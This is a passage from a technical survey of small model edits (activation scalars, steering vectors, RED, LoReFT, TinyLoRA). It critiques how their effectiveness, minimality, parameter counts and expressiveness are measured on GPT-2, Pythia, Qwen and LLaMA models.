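where the $\theta_j$ are all the trainable parameters of the edit. This penalty falls steadily as a parameter shrinks, so training pushes the ones that contribute little all the way to zero. It also charges for size, which a count would not. In the invented model, a scalar just above 0.8 on the early head is enough to make the model say "Paris" at β = −1. The late head, with its contribution of 0.1, would need a scalar above 16. Both edits use one number, but the $\ell_1$ penalty is twenty times as large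 for the late head, so training prefers the component that already matters.

Training then maximises the weighted sum

$$\Psi = E_m + \lambda_F F + \lambda_M M,$$

where the researcher chooses the weights $\lambda_F$ and $\lambda_M$. To evaluate a finished edit, Stoehr and colleagues set m to 0 for effectiveness, keep the faithfulness formula as it is, and count the parameters whose absolute value is at least 0.01.

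### How the scalars did against steering vectors

The experiments used two tasks with short, fixed prompts. In the country–capital task, as in the Berlin example, a false statement in the prompt conflicts with a fact the model learned in training. The other task, indirect object identification, gives the model an unfinished sentence such as "When Anne met with Tom, Tom gave the book to" and checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to "Anne" or "Tom". The models were versions of GPT-2 and Pythia with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

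On the smallest GPT-2, Stoehr and colleagues trained scalars and steering vectors at the attention and feed-forward outputs of every layer and token, trying four values each for the margin and the two weights. They then compared the edits on the Pareto frontier, which are those that no other edit beats on one measure without losing on the other. Scalars and steering vectors each made up about half of the frontier for effectiveness and faithfulness, but scalars made up about 85% of the frontier for effectiveness and minimality.

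Activation scaling needs far fewer parameters than steering vectors. GPT2-XL has 48 layers, so editing its residual stream on a 19-token prompt takes 48 × 19 = 912 scalars. Steering vectors at the same points take 1,459,200 numbers, because each activation vector in the model has 1,600 entries.

This also makes the 85% less impressive than it sounds. Stoehr and colleagues define a minimal intervention as one that alters activations in only a few locations, but they measure minimality by counting parameters. At a single location in GPT2-XL, a steering vector can have 1,600 parameters, while a scalar has one. Scalars would therefore score as more minimal in most such comparisons even if both edits changed the same locations, so counting locations would have been fairer.

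The paper describes the two edits as comparably effective, but one of its tables qualifies this claim. The table gives $E_0$ on the country–capital task for the smallest GPT-2, with the same training settings for every method. It includes a dynamic version of the scalars, in which each scalar depends on the activation it multiplies.

| Edit | Training prompts | Test prompts | Differently worded prompts |
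|---|---|---|---|
| Activation scalars | −0.99 | −1.57 | −2.66 |
| Steering vectors | −0.06 | −0.12 | −2.16 |
| Dynamic scalars | −0.11 | −0.30 | −2.10 |

These scores are average shortfalls in logits, summed over the two directions. If the shortfall of 1.57 were all in one direction, the unwanted answer would still be favored by odds of nearly five to one in a typical case. With the steering vectors' shortfall of 0.12, the two answers would be almost equally likely. We can't tell from the averages how many prompts failed, since a few bad failures could produce the same figure as many mild ones.

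Another difficulty is that an unedited model doesn't score zero. Its $\Delta^+$ and $\Delta^-$ are the same gap, so $E_0$ is minus the average size of that gap, which would be −1.6 in the Berlin example. Stoehr and colleagues don't give this baseline next to these figures, so it is hard to say whether −1.57 represents a strong edit of a model that is hard to steer or a weak edit of one that is easy to steer.

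The table and the frontier can both be right, because the frontier collects the best results from many settings, whereas the table uses one fixed setting that may have been a poor one for scalars. This probably means that scalars can match steering vectors on these tasks if they are tuned but can fall well short otherwise.

### Letting the text set the scalar

A scalar learned for the fifth token at the third layer multiplies the activation of whichever token is fifth. This works as long as every prompt has the same form. If two words are added at the beginning, the scalar meant for "Paris" is applied to a different word.

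In the dynamic version, each layer and site has one learned vector g, shared by all tokens, and the scalar for an activation vector h is

$$\alpha = g^{\top}\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}.$$

Dividing by the length of h leaves only its direction, so α is large when h points along g, negative when it points the other way and zero when the two are at right angles. With g = (1, 0) and h = (3, 4), the scalar is 0.6, and at β = 1 the activation grows to (4.8, 6.4). With h = (−3, 4), the scalar is −0.6 and the activation shrinks to (−1.2, 1.6). In effect, g is a probe that detects relevant tokens so that their activations can be scaled up or down wherever they occur. Unlike a rank-1 LoRA, which always adds the same direction, a dynamic scalar only rescales or reverses the existing activation.

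The extra parameters improve test effectiveness on familiar wording considerably, from −1.57 to −0.30, and let the same edit handle prompts of different lengths. A version trained on a mixture of tasks also did fairly well on each of them. On a new template, however, the dynamic scalars and the steering vectors scored practically the same (−2.10 and −2.16). Stoehr and colleagues were surprised that steering vectors worked as well as they did on the new template, since they are also tied to token positions. They suspect that much of the steering happens at the last token, which stays in the same place even when the rest of the prompt moves.

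For one site of GPT2-XL, the dynamic version needs 48 × 1,600 = 76,800 numbers, about 84 times as many as the 912 fixed scalars and one nineteenth as many as steering vectors need for the 19-token prompt. A person can still inspect the scalars it produces for a given prompt, but the rule that produces them is a list of 1,600 numbers per layer, which is no easier to read than a steering vector. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) also varies the steering strength with the input, with the aim of steering only when needed and preserving the model's other abilities.

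### What the learned numbers look like

Plotting the fixed scalars by layer and token shows where the edit acts. On one indirect-object prompt in GPT2-XL, training strengthened the activations at the correct name, mostly around layers 15 to 20, and weakened those at the other name. This pattern is sensible, and it emerged without anyone specifying which tokens were names.

The map partly matches the results of other methods. Earlier researchers had used direct logit attribution, which measures how far a component's output points towards the answer tokens in the output matrix, to identify a "memory head" in Pythia-1.4B (head 8 of layer 16). The scalars picked out many of the same heads as direct logit attribution, along with some in lower layers that it tends to miss. Stoehr and colleagues also used importance scores from older methods as scalars. Scores from activation patching steered the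 model successfully on the prompt they came from and on another country–capital conflict, while scores from direct logit attribution failed on both. The agreement is encouraging, but the methods aren't independent, because they all start from the difference between the same two logits.

Stoehr and colleagues' most interesting result came from fitting steering vectors to the same prompt five times on GPT2-XL. The vectors pointed in different directions each time, but the amounts by which their lengths changed ranked the locations for intervening in a similar order. It isn't surprising that many solutions exist, because a single prompt only weakly constrains more than a million parameters. Anyone who interpreted the directions from just one run would have been interpreting something at least partly arbitrary.

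This gives a reason to use activation scalars besides their small size, because they keep the part of the edit that was similar across runs and discard the part that varied. But the test covered only one prompt, and runs can also agree because intervening at certain locations easily changes the output, whether or not the unedited model relies on those locations to produce its answer.

### What the three criteria leave out

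In much of the interpretability literature, a faithful explanation is one that matches what the model computes. Stoehr and colleagues' measure of faithfulness instead concerns side effects, so an edit can score well on it while bypassing the model's own mechanism. A steering vector added after the last layer can raise the logit for "Paris" and lower the one for "Berlin" while hardly changing the others, but by then the model has already weighed the prompt against its memory. Activation scalars can't do this, because scaling the final activation vector multiplies every logit by the same factor, apart from the rescaling step before the output. It therefore either keeps "Berlin" ahead of "Paris" or reverses the ranking of the entire vocabulary.

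Even as a measure of side effects, it is narrow, because it compares the two models' predictions for only one token, directly after prompts from the task. An edit could pass this test and still garble the next paragraph or an unrelated conversation.

Minimality raises a different problem because a short list of locations is easily mistaken for an account of what those locations do. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) warned that a successful edit at a suspected location doesn't show that editing there was necessary, or that it was the best place to edit. Wang and Veitch (2025) give an example in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, which examines truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. They used probes to choose 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, then steered those heads with Inference-Time Intervention. Steering 16 random heads the same way worked much worse, which seemed to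 confirm that the probes had found where truthfulness is located.

Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could for each set of heads. Editing the random heads now often worked as well as editing the chosen ones, and about as well as training the whole model to be truthful. The earlier contrast had come from using a weak edit. They also tried 24 randomly picked heads one at a time and found five that were just as effective on their own, none of which the probes had rated highly. An edit to one head out of 1,024 is about as minimal as an edit can be, but it still didn't show where the model represents truth, because several other heads would have worked equally well.

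Their edits were more flexible than activation scalars because each adds a trained vector, which can make a head write something it never wrote before. A scalar can only amplify or reverse what the head already writes, so its success at a few places is probably better evidence about those places. Repeating the random-heads test with scalars would show how much better that evidence is.

The sparsity of the map also depends on choices made before training. Stoehr and colleagues note that a larger margin, more training or a weaker $\ell_1$ penalty moves the scalars further from zero. The same model and prompt could therefore produce a map with five bright spots or fifty. The objective also does not test whether a scaled activation has a known meaning.

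### Later tests on larger models

Stoehr and colleagues list their small models and small, synthetic tasks as limitations, and say they expect no trouble with larger models apart from the extra compute. Later work has tested closely related methods on larger models, with mixed results.

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, studied the conflict between prompt and memory in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Stoehr was a co-author, but this work replaced the scalars with a single trained direction in a single layer. The edit removes the last token's activation along that direction and substitutes a fixed value, 6 to follow the prompt or −6 to rely on memory. The control is one number, as with a scalar, but the direction has thousands of learned entries. Like the effectiveness term, the accuracy measure counts a question as a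 success only if the model can answer it both from the prompt and from memory. On a version of Llama-3.1 8B fine-tuned for the task, the edit succeeded on 83% of questions, compared with 95% when the prompt stated in words which source to use. The same direction reached 73% on the ordinary instruction-following model, where the written instruction did significantly worse. On the base model with no examples in the prompt, it scored 0%.

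Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, stayed closer to scaling. They find the few attention heads whose outputs align most closely with a concept's direction and multiply those outputs by a single number s, which corresponds to $1 + \beta\alpha$. In a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, they chose five heads for "French" and set s to −1. On 3,188 questions written in French, the share of answers in French dropped from 85.35% to 1.66%. Steering with a sparse-autoencoder feature reduced it to 3.98% at best, after a long search for the right strength. Amplifying five "reasoning" heads had a much smaller effect, a gain of 1.6% on a set of school mathematics problems.

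Scaling Su and colleagues' "San Francisco" heads caused the kind of damage that the faithfulness term was designed to penalise. With s at −1, the model no longer mentioned San Francisco when asked for five cities in California, but its list included New York City, London and Chicago. With s at 10,000, it repeated San Francisco over and over. Su and colleagues suspect that the feature they started from was too coarse and covered more than the city. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* likewise warns that scaling any unit that responds to several things changes all of them.

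The least favourable evidence for activation scaling comes from Lai, Fraser and Titov (2025), in *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*. They adapted Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to tasks such as commonsense questions and summarisation, with 200 training examples each. Their method learns which attention heads to edit and can both scale a head's output and add a vector to it. It handles the $\ell_0$ problem by giving each edit a random gate and penalising the probability that the gate is open, which changes smoothly, unlike a count of edits. When Lai and colleagues tested scaling and addition separately, addition consistently contributed more. Their scaling multiplied each entry of a head's output by its own number, so an activation scalar, which uses a single number per head, would presumably have helped even less. However, Stoehr and colleagues claimed only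 that scaling is enough to switch between two answers already available to the model, which is easier than learning a task from 200 examples.

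## What a parameter count measures

A trainable parameter is a number that someone adjusts to fit an edit. Researchers often treat the number of parameters as a measure of simplicity, probably because parameters are easy to count. Stoehr and colleagues did so even though they defined minimality by how many places an edit changes. At a given precision, the count shows how much storage an edit needs, but it is a much poorer guide to how much a person must learn to understand the edit.

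### A ladder of edit sizes

LLaMA-2 7B, which has 32 layers and activation vectors of 4,096 numbers, is a convenient reference model. The parameter counts of steering vectors, activation scalars and LoRAs on it are easy to work out, but two other edits need a little more explanation.

LoReFT is the main version of ReFT. At rank 4, it uses four vectors to define a subspace, four more to compute new values in that subspace from the current activation, and four constants.

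Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Parameter Efficiency in Fine-tuning via Representation Editing*, introduced representation editing, or RED. It multiplies each entry of a feed-forward part's output h by its own learned number, and then adds a learned vector:

$$h' = s \odot h + b,$$

where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. With h = (2, 1), s = (1.5, 0) and b = (0, 3), the result is (3, 3). Every entry of s starts at 1 and every entry of b at 0, so training begins from the unedited model.

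| Edit | Calculation | Trainable parameters | Storage at 16 bits each | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One activation scalar per layer | 32 × 1 | 32 | 64 bytes | 32 layers |
| One steering vector | 1 × 4,096 | 4,096 | 8 kB | 1 layer |
| Rank-1 LoRA on one square matrix | 2 × 4,096 | 8,192 | 16 kB | 1 matrix |
| Rank-4 LoReFT at one layer | 2 × 4 × 4,096 + 4 | 32,772 | 66 kB | 1 layer |
| One steering vector per layer | 32 × 4,096 | 131,072 | 262 kB | 32 layers |
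| RED at every layer | 32 × 2 × 4,096 | 262,144 | 524 kB | 32 layers |

RED includes two of the smaller edits as special cases. It is a steering vector at each layer when every multiplier is 1, and an activation scalar at each layer when the multipliers are equal and nothing is added. On LLaMA-2 7B, it has about 25,700 times fewer trainable parameters than full retraining. Wu and colleagues also tested it with RoBERTa base, a language model with 125 million weights, on a standard set of language-understanding tasks. RED averaged 84.3 with about 20,000 parameters, LoRA 84.7 with 300,000, and full retraining 85.6.

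*Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) describes an edit that falls between LoReFT and a vector per layer. It applies a rank-8 change to the activations at layer 14 of Qwen3-8B, plus one number that rescales the whole activation vector, for 65,537 parameters in total. The rescaling number is the only parameter a person could interpret by looking at it, and training left it within 1% of its neutral value.

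### What the count leaves out

The most obvious omission from a parameter count is the frozen model. An activation scalar can flip an answer only because billions of other weights have already produced both candidates. The count also depends on the basis, meaning the set of directions used to write down the edit. RED's 4,096 multipliers at a layer are written in the basis in which the model is stored. If someone rotated the residual stream and the matrices that use it, as Elhage and colleagues describe, those multipliers would generally become a full matrix of 16.8 million numbers, even though the edit would do exactly the same thing.

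A good basis can also reduce how many numbers it takes to specify an edit. Someone with a sparse autoencoder of 65,536 features can specify a steering vector by giving a feature's position in the dictionary and a strength. That takes two numbers instead of 4,096, but the dictionary's feature directions contain more than 250 million numbers.

A parameter count also leaves out the search for the edit. A researcher who tries 32 layers at ten strengths each and keeps the best result has chosen among 320 options, and recording that choice takes about 8.3 bits. This hardly matters for a steering vector of 65,536 bits, but it would add about half to the size of a single 16-bit edit. Choosing token positions adds more bits. The count also excludes the texts or training runs used to produce the edit. On a strict reading, a difference-in-means vector has no trained parameters, since nobody runs an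 optimiser, yet the contrasting texts determine all 4,096 of its numbers.

Other measures of size can order the same edits differently. Rank is the number of independent directions that a linear change can write to. By this measure, a rank-1 LoRA with 8,192 parameters is smaller than an activation scalar with one parameter, because the LoRA writes to one direction and the scalar changes all 4,096. The number of places where an edit is applied measures how widely it is spread, but not how complicated it is at each place. Counting bits accounts for precision, which matters because a single number with enough decimal places could in principle encode a whole book.

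Description length, the most complete of these measures, is the number of bits needed to write down an edit for a reader who already has the model and an agreed code. It includes the bits that specify the layer and any other setting the code doesn't fix. The reader can rebuild the edit exactly from this description without understanding it.

### From intrinsic dimension to TinyLoRA

Work on intrinsic dimension gave researchers reason to expect that edits with very few parameters could work, before anyone had trained one on a large language model. In this work, researchers restrict training to a few random directions in the space of all the weights and look for the smallest number of directions that recovers 90% of the performance of full training. Wu and colleagues cite a figure of 896 for RoBERTa base, compared with the 300,000 parameters that LoRA used on the same model. But because the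 directions are random, there is no reason to expect any one of the 896 parameters to correspond to anything a person could name.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) took this much further with a method called TinyLoRA. The method starts from the singular value decomposition, which rewrites a weight matrix as a sum of simple operations. Each operation measures how far the input points along one direction, multiplies the result by a fixed number (the singular value), and writes it out along another direction. TinyLoRA keeps the two operations with the largest singular values, which gives the truncated decomposition $U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where V holds the two input directions, Σ the two singular values and U the two output directions.

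An earlier method, LoRA-XS, inserts a trained 2-by-2 matrix R between the measuring and the writing, and adds the result to the original weights:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma R V^{\top}.$$

R determines how much of each measurement goes to each output direction. TinyLoRA doesn't train R's four entries. It builds R from fixed random matrices $P_1, \dots, P_u$ and trains only the amount of each one to include:

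$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} c_i P_i\Big)V^{\top}.$$

Suppose the only random matrix has rows (0.5, −1.2) and (0.3, 0.8), and training sets c to 0.1. Then R has rows (0.05, −0.12) and (0.03, 0.08). If an input has components of 1 and 2 along the first and second input directions, R turns these into −0.19 and 0.19. If the weight matrix has singular values of 10 and 6, its output shifts by −1.9 along the first output direction and 1.14 along the second. Doubling c would double both shifts, but no value of c could change the first without changing the second.

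The last step is to share trained numbers between matrices. Each layer of these models has seven weight matrices that TinyLoRA can edit, four in the attention part and three in the feed-forward part. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so it has 196 of these matrices. Training one number for each matrix gives 196 parameters. If groups of about 16 matrices share a number, 13 parameters remain, which is presumably where the 13 in Morris and colleagues' title comes from. If all 196 matrices share one number, that number changes the whole network.

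TinyLoRA's 13 parameters take up 26 bytes at 16 bits each. The steering vector in the table has about 300 times as many parameters, but it acts at one layer, whereas TinyLoRA changes nearly 200 matrices, each in its own random way. TinyLoRA is therefore the smaller edit by parameter count but the larger one by the number of places where it changes the model.

### What the 13 numbers achieved

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of about 7,500 school math word problems. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem four times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The model reached 91% accuracy with 13 trained parameters and 95% with 120. Supervised training, in which the model imitates given solutions, reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120.

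Their explanation is that a model trained by imitation has to absorb every detail of a solution, including wording that doesn't affect whether it is correct. A reward contains much less information (at most one bit per attempt if it only marks answers right or wrong), but all of it concerns success, so a small edit has less irrelevant material to store. This is plausible, but a later experiment complicates it. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a copy of the same model with a much larger adapter, then used that copy to grade the TinyLoRA version's own attempts token by token, which provides far more information than a reward. TinyLoRA earned about 10% higher training rewards this way than with reinforcement learning alone. The important factor may be that the model learns from its own attempts, and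 Morris and colleagues caution that supervised training could behave differently on text the model had written.

The size of the improvement is harder to establish. Morris and colleagues give a baseline of 76% in their text, so 13 parameters add 15 points. In their table of results on six mathematics benchmarks, the same model rises from 88.2% to 91.8% on GSM8K, a gain of only 3.6 points. They don't explain the difference. Someone may have copied the wrong figure, since 76.0% is the 3-billion-weight model's starting score in the table, or the two baselines may come from different test conditions. The second explanation has some support in the text, where the 3-billion-weight model gains more than 10 points to reach 70%, so it must have started below 60% rather than at the table's 76.0%.

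In the table, the 7B model's average score over the six benchmarks is 40.3 before training, 50.1 after training 13 parameters, 53.2 after training 196 and 55.2 after full training. Training 13 parameters gives 9.8 of the 14.9 points gained by full training, or about 66%, and training 196 gives about 87%.

These shares may not be meaningful. Morris and colleagues took the untrained and fully trained scores from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which lists them for Qwen2.5-7B, the base model before it was trained to follow instructions. If Morris and colleagues trained the Instruct version, as their table is labelled, they are measuring its progress between two scores of a different model.

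*How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing baseline. The untrained Instruct model scored 91.7% on GSM8K and averaged 51.4 across the six benchmarks, slightly above the 50.1 that Morris and colleagues report with 13 trained numbers. The two teams graded answers under different conditions, so a gap of about a point is weak evidence, but the 13 numbers may have added almost nothing. If the trained model was actually the base version and was mislabeled, the 66% figure holds.

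Kulkarni and colleagues also reran TinyLoRA on ten models. For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the baseline is not in doubt, and small edits do help. On MATH-500, a harder benchmark, reinforcement learning raised the model's score by 6.9 points with four parameters, 16.9 with 256, and 28.5 with a LoRA of 81 million parameters.

Those scores come from sampling, where the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. With greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely token, training four parameters added 0.8 points and training 256 added 3.1. Switching from sampling to greedy decoding raises the untrained model's score from 43.5% to 64.0%, a gain of 20.5 points. Multiplying every logit by the same large number would have nearly the same effect. That edit has one parameter and is easy to understand, and it beats 256 parameters of TinyLoRA on the sampled score.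 Training may therefore improve the sampled score partly by making the model's choices less random.

Other model families improve much less with so few parameters. Morris and colleagues found that Llama barely improved with fewer than five parameters and reached 85% on GSM8K with about 500. Qwen generally needed around a tenth as many for the same performance. Kulkarni and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with up to four parameters improved the base versions of Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek by at most 1.9 points. Within the Qwen family, larger models needed fewer parameters to get within 5% of full training. The task is the same in each case, so what the trained parameters can achieve depends heavily on the frozen model.

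Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs and that training only changes its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. They add that Qwen may have seen similar problems before. Consistent with this, Zeng and colleagues found that habits such as checking an answer or breaking a problem into steps were common in Qwen2.5-7B from the start and hardly changed when they trained all its weights. On this view, training 13 parameters is enough because it selects an ability that the other seven billion already encode.

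### Short without being readable

The 13 numbers are readable only in a limited sense. Anyone can write them down, but they are useless without the fixed directions and random matrices. The directions alone contain as many numbers as a rank-2 LoRA on the same weight matrices, which is millions. Someone who has the model can recompute most of this, but not always reliably. Kulkarni and colleagues took care to make the directions independent of the type of graphics processor, and they store the directions with every finished edit.

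The numbers have no known meaning either. Each number multiplies a random mixture of directions, and the mixture is different in every matrix that shares the number. Drawing new random matrices would change the effect of the third number, for example, throughout the network. If training then found an equally good edit, the original third number probably didn't represent anything in the model. The complete change to the weights might still have an interpretation, but a person would have to look for it in the edited network, as with a much larger LoRA. The rank-1 adapter for reasoning that other researchers have tried to interpret has far more parameters, but they can examine a direction in each matrix it changes.

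Morris and colleagues don't try to interpret individual numbers. Kulkarni and colleagues partly interpret one case. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B often ruins its greedy answers to GSM8K by repeating itself in a loop. An edit with two parameters raised its accuracy by 27.3 points from 41.5%, and they attribute part of the gain to suppressing the loop, which they say a single TinyLoRA direction can switch off. This fits the idea that small edits change style, but it only describes a difference in the output. It isn't clear that anyone has worked out what one of these numbers does inside a model.

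Short edits can be meaningful. The two-number description of a sparse-autoencoder feature is meaningful if the feature is, and the factor that multiplies every logit has an obvious effect. In both cases the meaning comes from the basis, but TinyLoRA deliberately uses a random basis.

### Sweeping and bounding a short edit

A defender of tiny edits might reply that people don't need to interpret a few numbers if they can test every value. This is realistic for a single 16-bit number, which has at most 65,536 values. Someone could plot the model's accuracy against a few dozen of them in an afternoon.

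The number of possible settings grows quickly with the number of parameters. Trying ten values for each of four parameters means testing 10,000 settings, and thirteen parameters would mean ten trillion. Kulkarni and colleagues score each setting on 256 problems, so the full four-parameter grid would take about 2.6 million answers, some 25 times as many as one of their typical reinforcement-learning runs. They instead use Bayesian optimisation, which tests fewer settings by fitting a statistical model to the scores so far and using it to choose the next setting. With up to four parameters, this did at least as well as reinforcement learning on most of the models. With 64 or 256, it did worse on average, and its results varied widely from run to run.

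Even a complete sweep of the parameters shows only how one measured quantity depends on them. Someone who measured accuracy and later wanted to know the effect on politeness would have to run the sweep again.

There is also a statistical reply, which Zhu and colleagues develop. A short edit can't memorise many training problems, so if it does well on them, it should do nearly as well on new problems of the same kind. Let $\hat R$ be the edited model's accuracy on m training problems, with n sampled answers to each, and let R be its true accuracy on new problems from the same source. If the compressed edit takes up C bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

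$$R \;\ge\; \hat R - \Big(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With 13 numbers of 16 bits each (C = 208), 7,500 problems, 64 answers per problem and 95% confidence, the penalty is about 12 points. An edited model that scored 91% in training would therefore be guaranteed at least 79% on new problems, which is above a baseline of 76% but below one of 88.2%. For a steering vector of 4,096 numbers at the same precision, the penalty would be nearly 200 points, making the guarantee worthless unless the vector were drastically compressed or there were far more problems.

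The formula doesn't depend on how the edit was found, so Zhu and colleagues could first train a large LoRA on Qwen3.5-4B, then use it as the teacher for a TinyLoRA edit, and finally round the edit's numbers to five possible values. They did this for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, with about 440,000 to 2.5 million training examples. The small edits kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy. The guaranteed accuracies were 6–11 points below the measured ones and 9–51 points above the unedited model's. Judging from the penalties they report, each compressed edit takes up roughly a kilobyte, so these edits are much longer than 13 numbers.

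The guarantee holds only if the code is fixed before anyone looks at the training results, so a researcher who tries several sets of random matrices and keeps the best must add that choice to C. The frozen model must also be independent of the training problems. If Qwen's original training data included GSM8K's problems, a short edit could bring back memorised answers, and the formula would no longer apply. The guarantee also doesn't extend to other kinds of input, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge.

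Within these limits, the bound improves predictability because the edit is short. The edit's meaning doesn't affect the bound, since a random-looking edit and one built from named concepts incur the same penalty if they have the same length. The bound also covers only the average of the score used to compute it. If an edit improved a model's mathematics but made it rude to anyone who asked about something else, a bound computed from mathematics scores would not reflect the rudeness.

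## What a small edit can and cannot make a model do

A researcher could use 4,096 trained numbers to add one vector to every activation at a layer, or to multiply each entry of the activation by its own factor. The two edits take up the same space, so a guarantee based on length is the same for both, even though they change the model in different ways.

An edit takes an activation vector h and changes it. The edit's *expressiveness* is the set of functions from h to the change in h that it can produce across all possible values of its trained parameters. This set is narrow for a steering vector because it makes the same change to every h.

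### Which edits can treat two inputs differently

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, and some prompts produce (1, 0) while others produce (−1, 0). Suppose also that an edit has to increase the second number of (1, 0) and decrease the second number of (−1, 0).

A constant vector can't do this, because if it moves (1, 0) up, it moves (−1, 0) up by the same amount. Scaling can't do it either, even with a separate multiplier for each entry, because the second entry of (1, 0) is zero and stays zero. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) makes the general point that amplifying a direction can't induce a feature that isn't already present. Scaling does respond to the input, though, which *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) considers an advantage. That paper multiplies selected entries of an activation and argues that a constant vector ignores how activations vary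 and can distort useful directions.

An edit with two vectors, u and w, solves the problem:

$$h' = h + u(w \cdot h).$$

With w = (1, 0), the product $w \cdot h$ is the first number of h. With u = (0, 1), the edit adds that number to the second number of h. So (1, 0) becomes (1, 1), and (−1, 0) becomes (−1, −1). This rank-1 edit depends on the input and has the same form as a rank-1 LoRA.

Researchers often suppress a behaviour by projection, which removes the part of h along a chosen direction. This is the same formula with w of length 1 and u = −w. Projection can also solve the toy task, but it shrinks the vectors. If w = (0.71, −0.71), then (1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5) and (−1, 0) becomes (−0.5, −0.5), so both move the right way but also closer to zero. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* explains how to build a projection into the weights. If a matrix W writes to the residual stream,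 replacing it with $W - w(w^{\top}W)$ removes the direction from everything W writes, without adding computation when the model runs.

| Edit | Change to h | Trained numbers, if h has d entries | Moves (1, 0) up and (−1, 0) down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant shift | v | d | No |
| Scaling | αh | 1 | No |
| Projection | −w(w·h) | d | Yes, but shrinks both |
| Rank-1, input-dependent | u(w·h) | 2d | Yes |
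| Change to a square weight matrix | ΔW x, where x is the matrix's input | d² | Yes, if x carries the first number |

These classes of edit are not all nested. The edit u(w·h) always gives opposite inputs opposite changes, so it can't move both (1, 0) and (−1, 0) up, as the constant vector (0, 1) does. Adding a constant, as in u(w·h + b), allows the edit to give the two points either the same change or opposite changes. It still can't move both points up and leave (0, 0) where it is, because the change at a midpoint is always the average of the changes at the two ends.

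A weight change is the most flexible edit in the table, but it acts in a different place. A layer's feed-forward part computes F(x) and adds it to the stream, giving x + F(x). Retraining its output matrix changes F(x) and leaves x alone, while editing the stream afterwards acts on the whole sum. If x = 4 and F(x) = 2, doubling the output weights gives 4 + 4, and halving the stream afterwards instead gives 2 + 1. Unless F can reproduce x, only the two together can give half of x plus the original F(x), or 2 + 2. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) proves that weight changes and steering can express different functions in this way, and reports that training both together outperformed training either alone on real datasets.

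### What later layers add

Expressiveness describes the change at the point of the edit, but the edited model as a whole can do more because the layers after the edit are nonlinear.

In the toy model, suppose the activation is (x, y) and the next layer has two units. The first computes max(0, x + y − 1) and raises the logit of "yes", while the second computes max(0, y − x − 1) and lowers it. Both units output zero for the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Adding the constant vector (0, 1) changes these activations to (1, 1), which switches on only the first unit, and (−1, 1), which switches on only the second. The same edit therefore raises the logit in one case and lowers it in the other.

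A constant vector can therefore have an input-dependent effect if the frozen layers already contain a suitable mechanism. The researcher can't choose what those layers do, so training can only search for a vector that makes them respond in the right way. The edit is also harder to interpret because the vector doesn't contain the condition that decides between "up" and "down".

### The parts of LoReFT

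LoReFT puts the condition into the edit. Its formula is

$$h' = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh).$$

The r rows of R have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and they define the subspace that the edit can change. The product Rh gives the current r coordinates of h in that subspace. Wh + b, where W and b are learned in training, gives the target coordinates, which can depend on the whole of h. Subtracting Rh from Wh + b gives the correction, and $R^{\top}$ turns this into a vector to add to h. The edit doesn't change the part of h at right angles to the subspace.

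For the toy task, let R = (0, 1), W = (1, 0) and b = 0. The edit copies the first number over the second, so (1, 0) becomes (1, 1) as before. But (1, 5) also becomes (1, 1), whereas adding u(w·h) would have turned it into (1, 6). LoReFT overwrites the value in the subspace instead of adding to it. *ReFT* applies this edit to a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt, and doesn't edit the tokens that the model generates.

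*ReFT* trained reduced versions of the formula on arithmetic word problems to test how much each part contributes. The scores below are average accuracies on four datasets.

| Edit | Formula | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant shift | $h + R^{\top}b$ | 31.3 | 39.5 |
| Overwriting with fixed values | $h + R^{\top}(b - Rh)$ | 37.1 | 47.4 |
| Input-dependent addition | $h + R^{\top}(Wh + b)$ | 42.9 | 49.3 |
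| Full LoReFT | $h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$ | 42.6 | 49.6 |

The constant shift and the fixed overwrite have the same number of parameters, but the overwrite scored 5.8 points higher on the smaller model and 7.9 higher on the larger. The parameter count overstates how expressive the constant shift is, because at rank 8, R and b contain more than eight times as many numbers as an activation vector, yet $R^{\top}b$ is only one vector. The input-dependent edits scored higher still, with twice as many parameters. The comparison probably favours LoReFT somewhat, because the reduced versions kept the training settings that suited the full version.

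On eight commonsense tasks with LLaMA-7B, LoReFT averaged 80.2 and LoRA, a larger edit, averaged 74.7, though LoReFT used about 27 times fewer parameters. On arithmetic, LoReFT scored lower than LoRA, 42.6 to 46.9. *ReFT* suggests that long worked solutions are harder to control because an edit made only at the prompt has less influence as the text gets longer.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and steering on AxBench

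Steering usually aims to bring a chosen concept into whatever the model writes, which is a different task from answering test questions. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built the first large benchmark for steering, *AXBENCH*, using the instruction-following versions of Gemma-2 with 2 and 9 billion weights. For each model and layer, they took 500 concept descriptions, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", from the labels of sparse-autoencoder features. They then had a language model write 72 example answers that include each concept, and paired these with 72 ordinary answers.

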